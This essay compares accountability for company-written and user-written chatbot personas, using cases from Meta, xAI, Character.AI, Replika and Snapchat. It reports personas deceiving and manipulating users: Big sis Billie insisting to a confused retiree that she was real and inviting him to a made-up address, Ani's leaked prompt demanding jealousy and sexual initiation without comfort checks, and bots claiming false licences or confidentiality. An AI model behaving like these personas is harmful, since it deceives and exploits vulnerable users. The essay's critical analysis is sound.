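# Accountability for Chatbot Characters: Company-Designed and User-Created Personas Compared

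## What separates a company's own chatbot character from one a user created?

A chatbot character, or persona, is a named identity with a set personality, which a language model plays by following written instructions. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. If it receives a description of a grumpy sea captain and a question about the weather, it will continue with something the captain might answer. The company that runs the service writes some characters, and users write others with a tool the company supplies. When a conversation with a character ends in harm, somebody has to answer for it, and it seems that it should matter whether the company or a user wrote the character.

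Meta has offered both company-designed and user-created characters. It announced an assistant called Meta AI and 28 characters of the first kind in *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023). In *Explaining AI Studio*, Rijo (2026) counts 14 characters played by public figures, including Snoop Dogg as a Dungeon Master and Tom Brady as a sports debater. Meta first used the name "AI studio" for the platform behind these characters. In July 2024, it opened a version to the public in the United States and said that "anyone can create AI characters" (Meta, 2024).

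Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind Character.AI in 2021. The service has relied on its users from the start, and they wrote most of its characters. The company also made some, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the company and put its audience at over 20 million people a month.

Replika, made by Luka, lets each user pick their companion's name, looks and traits. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead designed the animated "companions" it added to its chatbot Grok in July 2025. Sina's *马斯克推出30美元月费AI伴侣服务* (2026), a Chinese news item on the launch, describes Ani, a girl in gothic dress, and Bad Rudi, a cartoon red panda, both available to subscribers paying $30 a month.

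### The layers of a character

Each character is a set of layers rather than a separate program, and all the characters on a service usually share the same underlying model. The company trains that model or licenses it from someone else. Meta, for example, built AI Studio on its own Llama 3.1.

After basic training, the model goes through safety training, in which people or other programs grade its answers and the training pushes it towards the ones they approve. Most services also add filters, which are separate programs that check messages on the way in or out and can block them. Safety training changes the model itself and so affects every character it plays, whereas the company can make filters stricter for some characters than for others.

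The next layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before the conversation and that users usually never see. Google's tool for software developers, also called AI Studio, shows this layer. Rijo describes its "System Instructions" field, where developers can set standing rules for the model and change them mid-conversation. On a consumer service, the company controls that field.

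The character definition comes only after that. It consists of the name, description, greeting and sample dialogue that define the role the model plays. The picture and voice accompany it, though they mainly affect the person chatting. In Meta's tool, a user could set the name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline, starting from a template or from scratch.

The last layer is the ranking and placement that bring a character to someone's screen. It has no effect on what the character says. When Meta launched AI Studio, it featured a handful of characters written by outsiders, including a chef's guide to local dining customs and a dog that hands out affirmations.

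| Layer | Company-designed character | User-created character |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Company | Company |
| Safety training and filters | Company | Company |
| System prompt | Company | Company |
| Character definition | Company | User, within the fields the tool offers |
| Name, image and voice | Company, sometimes under a celebrity's licence | User, within the company's options and rules |
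| Ranking and placement | Company | Company, once the user has chosen to share the character |

A company can restrict access to the characters its users create as well as to its own. In January 2026, Meta cut off teenagers worldwide from its AI characters while it built versions it considered suitable for them (Oreskovic, 2026). Adults kept their access. The pause included characters that users had created, and those users had no part in the decision.

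Then in August Meta stopped people from creating new characters in AI Studio or editing existing ones. Existing characters stayed up, and Meta said it was upgrading them to its "latest model infrastructure". A cooking character that a user wrote for Llama 3.1 in 2024 may therefore now run on quite a different model and give different answers, even though its definition hasn't changed.

### One message through both stacks

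Suppose a chatbot character called Nonna Pia is a retired cook who teases people and keeps her answers short. In one version the company's staff wrote her, and in the other a user named Tom wrote her and shared her with the public. A second user, Amira, messages Nonna Pia to say that she has burnt the rice again and to ask what she did wrong.

Amira had to find Nonna Pia to get that far, and the company's ranking determined how easy that was. The staff may have pinned their own version to the top of the page, whereas Tom's was ranked against everybody else's.

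When Amira presses send, a filter checks her message and lets it through. The company's software then combines the system prompt, the definition of Nonna Pia, the conversation so far, and the line about the rice into one long text. The system prompt might tell the model to stay under a hundred words and to admit to being an AI if anyone asks. From this text, the model produces a reply a few letters at a time, telling Amira that the heat was too high and that she should leave the lid alone next time. A filter checks the reply, and the app displays it next to a picture of an old woman in an apron. This is the general pattern, though the details differ between services.

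If Tom's definition matched the staff's word for word, and the company treated both versions alike, the model would receive the same text for either Nonna Pia, with nothing to identify who wrote it. Each possible reply would be exactly as likely from one as from the other. Tom influences his character's reply to Amira only through the definition he wrote, and the company's model composes the replies for both versions.

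This is a fairly strong reason to treat the two kinds of character alike, but it isn't conclusive, because a character's definition can greatly change the model's replies. If Tom had written that Nonna Pia insults anyone who burns rice, Amira would probably have been insulted, possibly before anyone at the company had read that line. With its own Nonna Pia, the company would have known about the line because its staff wrote her. The clearest difference between the two versions is therefore what the company knew beforehand. The model produces the reply in nearly the same way for both. A company may also choose to run the two kinds under different filters or system prompts, in which case the company itself creates the difference.

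### The range of authorship

Real services do not fit neatly into two groups. Default assistants such as Meta AI are the purest company products. Another is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026 and that "proactively helps people meet their goals", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). These assistants have a name and a manner but not much of a role to play. Ani and Bad Rudi do have roles, but a company is still their only author.

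A licensed celebrity character involves another party, the celebrity, who supplies the likeness while the company supplies the personality. Kendall Jenner's character in Meta's 2023 cast had her face, the name Billie and the description "No-BS, ride-or-die companion". Meta compared this to actors playing parts in a film. Fortune (2023) suggested that younger users might miss the distinction between the celebrity and the character. Meta withdrew the celebrity characters around the time it opened AI Studio, The Keyword reported, although a variant of Jenner's, "Big sis Billie", remained.

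The closest thing in AI Studio is what Meta calls a creator AI, which it lists separately from the characters that anyone can make. A creator AI is an extension of a real person's Instagram profile and answers messages on that person's behalf. The creator decides which topics it avoids, which links it shares and whom it replies to, and so has much more control than Jenner's published role implied.

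The distinction is less clear when a company's own employee makes the character. In August 2025 Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* found dozens of such characters on Meta's platforms. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two Taylor Swift "parodies". She had also made other characters, including one that introduced itself as a dominatrix. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said her characters were part of product testing. According to their counters, people had interacted with them more than 10 million times in all. It is hard to see these characters as user-created in any sense that would help Meta, because if the work was product testing, she was doing it for the company, and on a very large scale. Meta has since removed them, and no current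 service openly offers characters of this type.

Replika falls roughly midway between a company-designed character and a user-created one. Luka builds the companion, and each user adjusts some of its features and chats with their own version.

A public character on Character.AI involves three parties: the user who writes its definition, the company, and the strangers who talk to it. A private character, which AI Studio allowed under the description "just for you", involves only two, because the author is also the person chatting. A user writes the character in both cases, but the cases differ in who could get hurt and whether the company helped the character find an audience. Someone harmed by a public character may never have seen its instructions, while someone harmed by a private one wrote at least part of them.

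Several of these services are in poor shape at the end of 2026. Meta's existing characters still run, but nobody can add new ones. Character.AI is still running in bankruptcy and has chosen a buyer that intends to keep the platform going, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale includes 21 million user accounts. The status of Replika and xAI's companions in December is less well documented. Sina's item, for example, covers Ani's launch and price but does not establish that xAI still offers the character.

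### What it means to be accountable

Accountability for a character means that when it does harm, someone owes an explanation of what happened, a correction so that it stops, and payment where the harm calls for it. These duties may fall on different people, and different kinds of pressure lead people to meet them.

Legal liability is the narrowest kind of accountability. A person or company is liable when a court or regulator can order them, under existing law, to pay or to change what they do. Internal responsibility lies with the people inside the company who approved a character, or the rules it runs under, and have the power to change them. Public answerability is the loosest kind. Users, journalists and legislators can demand reasons from a company even if no law requires it to answer, and a company that refuses may lose customers or be investigated.

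Companies and individuals are often responsible for a failure, or required to explain it, without being legally liable for it. A company can win in court and still have to explain itself to a Senate committee, and an engineer can be responsible for a filter that failed without owing anyone money.

The three conflict in the celebrity characters that Reuters tested. Some of the characters produced intimate pictures of the stars they imitated, and one, which a user had modelled on a 16-year-old actor, produced a shirtless image of him. Stone told Reuters that Meta's tools should not have made those images, and that the lingerie pictures came from a failure to enforce policies that already banned them. He added that celebrity characters were acceptable if they carried a parody label, which some did not. His explanation did not depend on whether a user or an employee had written the character,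 and Meta is responsible for faulty image tools and poor enforcement in either case.

Meta deleted about a dozen of the characters shortly before the story ran, and Stone declined to say why.

Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the characters would qualify for California's exception for entirely new work, since they just used the stars' images. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, said that well-known artists could bring a claim, meaning one against Meta. In the remarks Reuters quoted, neither man discussed suing the users who had written most of these characters.

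A user who created a harmful character would usually struggle to pay for serious harm. Until August 2026, users could correct an AI Studio character they had created by rewriting its definition. Now they can take the character down, but only Meta can change how it behaves.

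## What did companies intend when they designed their own characters?

A company that writes its own character usually leaves some record of what it intended. It states a purpose at launch, though the character's instructions, if they leak, may contain a different one. The app's rewards show which habits the company hoped to encourage, and its changes after complaints show which of those habits it was willing to give up. This record is more complete for some characters than for others. Most of the instructions for Meta's Big sis Billie, the best-known character of this kind, have never been made public.

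### Big sis Billie and Thongbue Wongbandue

When Meta launched its characters in 2023, it presented them as entertainment. It wanted AIs with "more personality, opinions, and interests" than an assistant, and it hired celebrities because talking to the characters "should feel like talking to familiar people". Billie, played by Kendall Jenner, was a cheerful, confident older-sister figure who offered advice on any personal problem.

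Meta called the celebrity characters a learning experience when it deleted them. It kept one variant, Big sis Billie, on Facebook Messenger, but replaced Jenner's face with a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman. Billie's greeting stayed the same and began by introducing her as "your older sister and confidante".

Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, described a man who answered that greeting, using the full chat transcript and interviews with his family. Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. After a stroke in 2017, he never regained the concentration to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

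Nobody knows how Bue came across Billie. His first message was the single letter "T", probably a typing slip, and the chatbot answered it. His daughter Julie said every message it sent after that was "incredibly flirty" and ended in heart emojis. Bue at first addressed Billie as his sister and suggested she visit him. The chatbot asked whether he meant "a sisterly sleepover" or something more. He explained in garbled messages that he had had a stroke, was confused, and liked her. Horwitz found no point in the transcript where Bue asked for or started romantic roleplay.

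The chatbot then told Bue it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". He tried to slow things down and said they should meet first. It proposed visiting him that weekend, but he offered to go to her instead. He repeatedly asked whether she was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where she lived, it gave him an apartment number at 123 Main Street in New York and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

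On 25 March 2025, Bue packed a bag. Linda hid his phone, Julie tried to talk him out of going, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At about 8:45 p.m. he jogged off towards the train station. Around half an hour later he fell near a car park at Rutgers University and injured his head and neck. His family found the messages the next day. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

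The conversation did carry labels. A notice at the top warned that AI had generated the messages and that some might be "inaccurate or inappropriate", but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. That left only the letters "AI" in small type under her name. Beside her picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, and the chatbot insisted to a man with a failing memory that it was real.

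Meta declined to comment on Bue's death and did not answer questions about why it lets chatbots tell users they are real people or start romantic conversations. It did say that Big sis Billie was not Jenner and did not claim to be. Nothing Horwitz quotes from the transcript suggests that Bue thought she was Jenner.

### What Meta wrote and what the model improvised

Meta chose Billie's name, her role as an older sister, the greeting, the picture, the labels and the place in Messenger. The model wrote the individual replies. Horwitz's report does not include the rest of Billie's definition or whatever system prompt Meta was using, so Meta may or may not have told the model that Billie should flirt. The public text suggests a sibling rather than a girlfriend.

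The address is almost certainly improvised. "123 Main Street" is the stock example of an American address, and 404 is the error code for a missing web page. A Meta employee is very unlikely to have written either into a character and approved it.

The flirting, however, wasn't unique to Billie. Four months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta personas. They routinely presented themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly turned them down, often suggested meeting in person, and assured the reporter that they were real. Billie proposed a date at Blu33, a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in New York.

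When several characters with different definitions behave in the same way, the most likely cause is something they share, such as the model, its training or a system prompt. Meta's content standards, the rules for the staff and contractors who train its chatbots, allowed romantic roleplay with adults and did not restrict characters from claiming to be real or proposing to meet. The model made up the invitation to Bue, but Meta's rules did not prohibit that sort of invitation. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed the parts on romantic talk with children and kept the parts on adults.

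If this is right, a sister character written by an ordinary user in AI Studio might have sent Bue much the same messages. Meta's authorship of Billie would then matter less for what she told him than for its other choices about her, such as keeping her when it deleted the rest of the celebrity cast and giving her a badge.

### Liv

People objected to the part of Liv that Meta had written. PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025) describes Liv as an Instagram account with a verified tick, a label identifying her as an AI managed by Meta, and a biography that began "Proud Black queer momma of 2". She dated from 2023. Meta left her and the other non-celebrity characters up when it deleted the celebrity ones in July 2024, according to People of Color in Tech's *Meta Deletes AI Characters After Backlash Over Racist Profiles* (2025).

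Few people paid attention until a Meta vice-president told the Financial Times in December 2024 that the company expected AIs to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". Users looked for examples and found Liv, which had stopped posting but still answered messages.

Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist, asked the chatbot Liv about the people who had made her. Liv answered that the team was predominantly white and included no Black creators, and added that her existence "currently perpetuates harm". Futurism's *Fake Friends* gives the answer with a full tally of 12 people, ten of them white men. The tally may be right, but Liv's answer is very weak evidence for it. Many readers took the answer as a confession, yet a model has no information about who wrote a character unless somebody puts it into the model's instructions or training, and models often go along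 with leading questions.

The biography is much better evidence than the model's replies. Meta published it under its own label, and critics who complained of "digital blackface" did not need any replies to make their case. The biography shows that Meta chose to present a product as a Black queer mother, but not why. Meta had said only that its characters would have "unique backstories".

Meta removed Liv and the remaining profiles on 3 January 2025. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reports the company's explanation that a bug had stopped people from blocking the accounts and that removing them would fix it. Meta's spokeswoman, Liz Sweeney, added that the interview had described a vision, not announced a new product. In its explanation, Meta conceded nothing about the character itself. Axios put the number of removed profiles at 28, which is probably too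 high, since it matches the whole 2023 cast and the celebrities had already gone.

### Ani

xAI said very little about what Ani was for when it launched her in July 2025. The description that Social Media Today printed, "Fun way to engage with AI!", came from Grok itself. A job advertisement was more informative. xAI was looking for an engineer to work on "waifus", a Japanese term for fictional characters who become romantic partners, as Euronews (2025) reported.

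Her instructions are a far better source, and they became public almost immediately. On 14 July, an X user posted what he said was the text, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website later exposed the prompts for Ani and other personas. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, quoted lines that the Washington Post had obtained from the site's source code and verified. A longer unofficial copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, contains those lines and many others for which it is the only source.

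That copy starts with a mild description of Ani, who is 22, grew up in a small town with a dog named Dominus, and is secretly a bit of a nerd. The model should talk as if she has just met the user and already rather likes them. Further down, she is the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a codependent relationship. She expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", to the point of shouting expletives. The model should be sexually explicit and "initiate most of the time". It should also avoid asking whether the user is comfortable with a subject, on the grounds that asking "feels unnatural".

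Some of these lines contradict each other. According to them, Ani has just met the user but is also in a committed relationship with them. If the user is rude, she should turn cold and distant according to one passage and shout according to another. The text reads like several people's drafts pasted together, so some lines may not reflect a considered decision by the company.

However, the lines about holding on to the user fit with much other evidence. Another Grok companion had instructions to create a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now", and a third had instructions to add a question or a story if the conversation stalled. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk had championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend conversing with the chatbot. He also personally oversaw Ani's development, according to a Wall Street Journal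 report cited in The Daily Beast's *Musk Ordered Staff to Hand Over Biometric Data*. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment.

The app around Ani served the same purpose. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests that the nonprofit, which reviews media for families, ran between November 2025 and January 2026 using accounts for ages 13 to 17. Spending time with a companion and doing things it "likes" raised the user's relationship level. Keeping up a streak of unbroken use unlocked clothing for the character. Notifications invited users to continue conversations, some of them sexual. Full access cost money. *I tried Grok’s new companion feature*, a Tom's Guide review, reports that the reviewer left Ani for a while and came back to the line "Time moves so slowly when you're not here."

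After criticism, xAI restricted who could talk to Ani. At launch, users could open her even in the app's kid mode, according to Inbox.lv's *Elon Musk's AI Grok offers sexualized anime bot*. By the time of Common Sense Media's tests, users who gave an age under 18 in the app could talk only to Good Rudi, a gentler version of the red panda. The restriction was weak, because the website did not ask for an age and, in long conversations, Good Rudi began replying in the adult companions' voices with explicit content. It is unknown whether xAI also toned down Ani's instructions.

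xAI's companions drew less engagement than the company had expected, which frustrated Musk, according to a Financial Times report cited in Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). That expectation is also evidence that xAI intended the companions to attract engagement, and it doesn't depend on interpreting a prompt.

### My AI and Replika

Snapchat's My AI had a much blander persona. Snap, which runs the messaging app, built it on OpenAI's models and released it to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to everyone that April. Snap suggested asking it for gift ideas, weekend plans and recipes. Users could rename it and dress its cartoon avatar.

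Snap's more aggressive choice was to pin My AI to the top of the chat list, above the user's friends. At first, only subscribers could remove it. Many Snapchat users are teenagers, so this put the chatbot in front of millions of children, and even a friendly helper with no romantic script can harm them. Journalists and campaigners who posed as teenagers soon got unsuitable advice about alcohol and sex. Snap responded by giving the model the user's age, based on their date of birth, and by letting parents see whether their children were using it. My AI later drew regulators' attention.

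Replika's maker, Luka, advertised it as "the AI companion who cares". Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier built a chatbot from the messages of a friend who had died. Replika rewarded users for chatting well before Ani did, giving them experience points and letting them rise through levels. Users could also spend coins and gems on clothes and personality traits for their companion, and Luka charged for romantic relationships.

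In February 2023, Luka cut off erotic conversation, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users were distraught and said their partner had changed overnight. In March, after customers complained, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. Some users had spent months or years shaping their companions and talking to them, yet Luka could remove and restore a large part of the relationship. Luka had been selling romance, so it evidently meant romance to be part of the product.

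### Kentucky's claim about Character.AI's own characters

Character.AI is known for characters that users write, but the Kentucky Attorney General alleges in his lawsuit that the company itself created "many" of the millions available. He also alleges that it attracts people, including children, by creating characters "based on demand and market trends", including some for brand campaigns and holiday marketing.

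If this is true, it is harder to see Character.AI as a neutral host for characters that other people created. A company that watches what users want and then writes characters to match has a commercial purpose for each one, and can't easily say that it only supplied the tool.

But the allegation is thin as it stands. The paragraphs that make it don't identify any character as the company's own or give a number. The complaint cites a report that the service had more than 100 million characters by August 2025, so "many" could mean several thousand and still be a tiny fraction. A Father Christmas written for December is also harmless in itself. For the allegation to matter, Kentucky would need to connect a character the company wrote with somebody's injury. Character.AI's records presumably show which account created each character, so it should be fairly easy to settle which ones the company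 wrote if the case gets that far.

Horwitz asked the company about an earlier suit, in which a Florida mother alleges that a character caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. A spokesperson declined to discuss the suit but said that the company prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people and has put safeguards on their conversations with children.

### How far a written persona proves intent

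The argument for treating a persona as evidence of the company's intent is that the company writes the instructions to affect what the model does. It also writes them before any user arrives, so the user can't be blamed for them. If the instructions call for jealousy and the character then acts jealous, it is doing what the company asked for.

Lawyers for Jess Asato, a British MP, are arguing along these lines in a lawsuit against xAI over sexualised images that X users made of her with Grok. They rely heavily on the chatbot's system prompt, which they allege set "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and instructed Grok to "assume good intent", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). They also describe a video with details that they say no user had requested, such as attackers pulling up her clothing.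 When JURIST reported on the claim in July, xAI had neither filed a defence nor responded to a request for comment. The same reasoning would apply to Ani with little change, although the case doesn't concern companions.

The usual reply is that a persona sets the tone and the model generates the wording. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a version of this point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts," he said, because they are still predicting the next word. xAI had just instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days it was producing antisemitic posts.

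Willison (2025) reproduced a statement from Grok's X account describing experiments called ablations, in which engineers removed parts of the model's instructions to check whether the problem behaviour went away. According to the statement, they traced the behaviour to three lines, one of which told the model to reply "just like a human" and to "keep it engaging".

Individual lines do have effects, and a company can find out which line is responsible when it wants to. This weakens the argument that instructions are too loose to matter. But the line in question was quite bland, and few people reading it beforehand would have predicted praise for Hitler. An instruction can cause something terrible that whoever wrote it didn't want. That may be a failure to test properly, which is a serious charge but a different one from intending the result.

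The most important factor seems to be how closely the written line describes the conduct that people complain about. Suppose the staff's version of Nonna Pia, the retired cook, had included the line about insulting anyone who burns rice. The model would still generate the specific insult, but the staff would have decided that she should give one. If she then gave Amira a false address in Naples, that line would not explain it. The company characters differ a great deal in this respect.

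| Conduct | Closest text the company is known to have written | What it shows about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Big sis Billie flirts with Bue | "your older sister and confidante" | Little; a cause shared by Meta's characters is likelier |
| Big sis Billie gives him an address | None | Nothing; the model improvised it |
| Liv appears as a Black queer mother | Her published biography | Meta chose the identity |
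| Grok's companions act possessively | For Ani, "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" | xAI asked for it in Ani's case |
| Ani steers conversations towards sex | "initiate most of the time" | xAI asked for it |

The tone argument mostly fails for the last two rows. "Girly, cute" sets a tone, but "initiate most of the time" and the instruction not to ask whether the user is comfortable are orders about what to do. Common Sense Media found that Grok's companions were possessive and compared themselves with users' real friends. This is roughly what one would expect from such orders, though Common Sense Media did not report which companion did what.

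Even then, a company can intend a character's conduct without intending harm. xAI could say that an adult who pays for a jealous anime girlfriend knows she is fiction and wants her to be jealous, much as a reader of romance novels does. As far as is known, xAI hasn't said this, but it would be a reasonable defence for many users. It is much weaker for a 14-year-old who can use a website without giving an age. It also doesn't explain the streaks and notifications, which are there to bring the user back and don't improve the story.

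Context also matters, because an opponent will quote the worst lines. The prompts in Asato's case also told Grok not to help users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity", according to GDN Online. A court or regulator would want the whole text, its dates and earlier versions, and some idea of who approved it, but leaks rarely supply all of that. Ani's instructions became public through a carelessly run website, and Billie's have not become public. The company that hid its prompts better therefore currently faces less evidence of this kind, which is a poor basis for deciding which company behaved worse.

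A persona is evidence of what its author intended, and a company is the author of its own characters. If a user had typed Ani's lines into Character.AI's creation form, those lines would be evidence of what the user wanted, and we would have to infer the company's intentions from the form, the model and the rewards around it.

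## How much of a user-created character is the user's work?

With Meta's AI Studio, Tom could have made his Nonna Pia by writing a single sentence. Meta's software would have drafted most of the rest, and he could have rewritten the draft or left it as it was. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), a guide for people making characters, describes the process at launch, two years before Meta closed the tool to new characters.

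### Filling in the form

If Tom had started from a template, Meta would have supplied a description for him to edit. Aussiedlerbote's *You Can Make Your Own Chatbot With Meta's 'AI Studio'*, a walkthrough of the tool, lists "Loyal bestie" and "Attentive listener" among the ready-made personalities. It puts the limit for a user's own description at 1,000 characters, or under 200 words. Meta generated a name, a tagline and four possible profile pictures from the description. It also drafted the longer instructions that the model would follow.

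The creator could then edit three fields: a description of who the character was, instructions for how it behaved, and example responses for the model to mimic. Meta recommended firm commands with no "please", since "the AI won't mind". To stop Nonna Pia from discussing cryptocurrency, Tom could write "You REFUSE to discuss cryptocurrency" and add a sample refusal in her voice. He could check whether it worked in a test chat beside the form.

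A welcome message and suggested opening lines for users came next. By default, Meta let every character produce images on request and remember what the user had told it in earlier conversations. Creators could add web search or let the character send unrequested pictures.

On Character.AI, the creator supplies much the same things: a name, a description, a greeting and sample dialogue. The greeting can be up to 500 characters long, according to OniiChat's *Greeting*, which appears to be a copy of Character.AI's guide for creators. The creator's username appears beside the greeting because "the system did not generate this text". After the greeting, the model writes everything the character says. Users' ratings of the replies could also slowly change how a character talked, so the creator did not entirely control its manner.

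### Review and promotion

In AI Studio, a creator could keep a character private, share it with close friends or open it to everyone. A private character needed no approval, but Meta reviewed any other character before it went live and could reject it. Meta also reviewed edits, and the old version stayed up in the meantime. Meta did not say in the handbook whether people or software did the reviewing.

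This slightly changes the comparison between the two Nonna Pias. If Tom had written that she insults anyone who burns rice, Meta would have had that line in its queue before any stranger chatted with her. Perhaps nobody would have read it closely, but Meta could hardly claim it had no chance to.

According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, Character.AI's guidelines mention "hundreds of millions" of user-created characters, so people can have read only a small share of them. ConductAtlas describes the company's moderation as a mix of automated tools, human review and filters on the model.

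Public characters in AI Studio appeared in search, and sometimes on the front page, with the creator's account name. Meta encouraged creators to advertise their characters on their own profiles and in direct messages, but it did not explain in the handbook how it ranked characters. On Character.AI, creators can make their characters public, unlisted or private, according to the privacy company DeleteMe.

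The company decides who can see a public character, even one that a user wrote. Dupré reported in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* that Character.AI appeared to have blocked everyone under 18 from some of its most popular characters, including figures from well-known fiction and celebrities such as Elon Musk and Selena Gomez. The people who had written these characters lost their teenage audience even though they had not changed them. The company was facing two lawsuits involving minors at the time.

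### The rules creators accept

In *Policies*, Meta applies its Community Standards to everyone and to AI-generated content, so a user's character and Big sis Billie formally come under the same public rules. Meta also bans "direct impersonation" of real people, though it accepts parodies. It was more relaxed about advice. In the handbook, it promoted characters that people could vent to and asked creators to make sure an expert character's sample answers were accurate.

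Character.AI's published rules on advice are stricter. Its community guidelines, as quoted by ConductAtlas, forbid users to "seek to receive or provide medical, legal, financial, or tax advice", so someone who asks a doctor character about a rash would break the rule along with the character's creator. The company's terms of service also forbid users to take a real person's name, likeness or persona without permission, except for parody or commentary, according to Terms.Law (2026), an automated review that quotes many of the clauses.

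The guidelines prohibit child sexual abuse material. ConductAtlas also listed a ban on pornography and nudity but later withheld the quotation, so the rule's exact wording is uncertain. The minimum age is 13, or 16 in the European Economic Area and the UK. In October 2025, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that children can still get access by entering a false birth date. Character.AI says it has introduced age assurance.

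The company enforces all of this itself. It can remove a character, suspend or ban the creator, or report them to the police. Under its terms, it can also close an account for any reason and without notice.

These powers did not keep out characters that seem to break the rules. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained about a "Therapist" on Character.AI that introduced itself as a Licensed Clinical Professional Counselor who had worked in therapy since 1999. The federation also alleged that chatbots told users "everything you say to me is confidential", although the company's privacy policy let it use what they typed. Character.AI has said it prominently tells users that its characters aren't real people. Its terms also instruct users to treat the replies as fiction, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

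The introduction containing the false licence reads like a greeting, and if it is one, the creator probably typed it. The false promise of confidentiality looks more like something the model produced partway through a conversation. If so, a rule for creators could have stopped the false licence but would have done little about the promise.

A company's own characters don't go through most of this process. Meta can reject characters that users create, but no one outside the company can reject the ones it creates itself. The impersonation rule also wouldn't have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, because Billie claimed to be a real woman but not any particular one. A Character.AI spokesperson said that users generate all of the characters on its service, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), but Kentucky later alleged that the company made many of them.

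### Who owns Nonna Pia

Under Character.AI's terms, Tom would own Nonna Pia, the character he created, but Amira would own what Nonna Pia says to her. The clause in ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content License* gives ownership of generated content to the user who generates it, "as between you and Character.AI", even when the character belongs to someone else.

The company takes a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use both the character and the replies "for any purpose". The licence continues after Tom closes his account, and according to Terms.Law, the company reserves the right to keep popular public characters active after their creators leave. The licence is transferable, so whoever buys the service out of bankruptcy can presumably take it over.

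Tom accepts much of the legal risk in return. Users release the company from "any and all losses" connected with their use, and they agree to indemnify it, which means covering its costs if someone else sues. The company limits its own liability to the greater of $100 or what the user has paid, and requires users to bring claims within a year. Courts may not enforce every part of this. The contract also can't determine what Tom or the company owes to a person who never agreed to it, such as an actor whose face he used.

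Tom's ownership may not be worth much either. Copyright in the United States depends on human authorship, and how far it protects material that a model generated is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, considered the example of a detective whom artists conceive with AI and then develop themselves, adding new drawings, a fondness for cats and a series of books. The firm was unsure whether even that much human work would earn the character copyright, and thought an answer could be years away. Someone who typed one sentence into AI Studio and accepted the suggested name and picture would have a far weaker claim.

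Copyright is an imperfect guide to responsibility, however. A person who sets up a character to harass a neighbour is responsible for that, even if they hold no copyright in the words it produces.

### The celebrity characters

Over several weeks in 2025, Reuters tested celebrity characters that included versions of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. The characters often insisted that they were the real stars, routinely made sexual advances and often invited the tester to meet them. When asked for intimate pictures, the adult characters produced photorealistic images of the women in bathtubs or lingerie.

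Users had made many of these characters, but the Meta product leader made two Swift "parodies". One asked the tester, "Do you like blonde girls, Jeff?", and proposed a love story. The Swift characters also invited the tester to the singer's Nashville home and tour bus.

The same employee had made a version of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton, a "Brother's Hot Best Friend", and a "Roman Empire Simulator" that offered to cast the user as an 18-year-old peasant sold into sexual slavery.

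Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called her characters, which had more than 10 million interactions, product tests. She declined to comment. Meta took the characters down shortly after Reuters began trying them. Just before the story came out, Meta deleted about a dozen celebrity characters, some labeled as parody and some not.

The employee's characters were Meta's if we go by the job she was doing, but if we go by how they were made, they may have been no different from Tom's, since any user could have typed the same lines into AI Studio. A stranger chatting with her Taylor Swift character would have had little reason to suspect that a Meta product leader had written it. Stone's explanation supports treating the characters as Meta's, but it also means that Meta ran a test on the public with characters that imitated real people without their permission.

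The celebrity characters made by users aren't purely user-created either. The user who modelled a character on a teenage actor chose to imitate a child, which is serious. But the character was able to produce a shirtless picture of him only because Meta let every character make images. The character was also public, so if Meta was still running the review it had described in 2024, Meta had approved a chatbot of a 16-year-old.

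The parody rule also gave Meta a part in these characters because, according to Stone, a celebrity character was acceptable only if Meta labeled it as parody. That label seems inadequate for characters that insist they are the real person.

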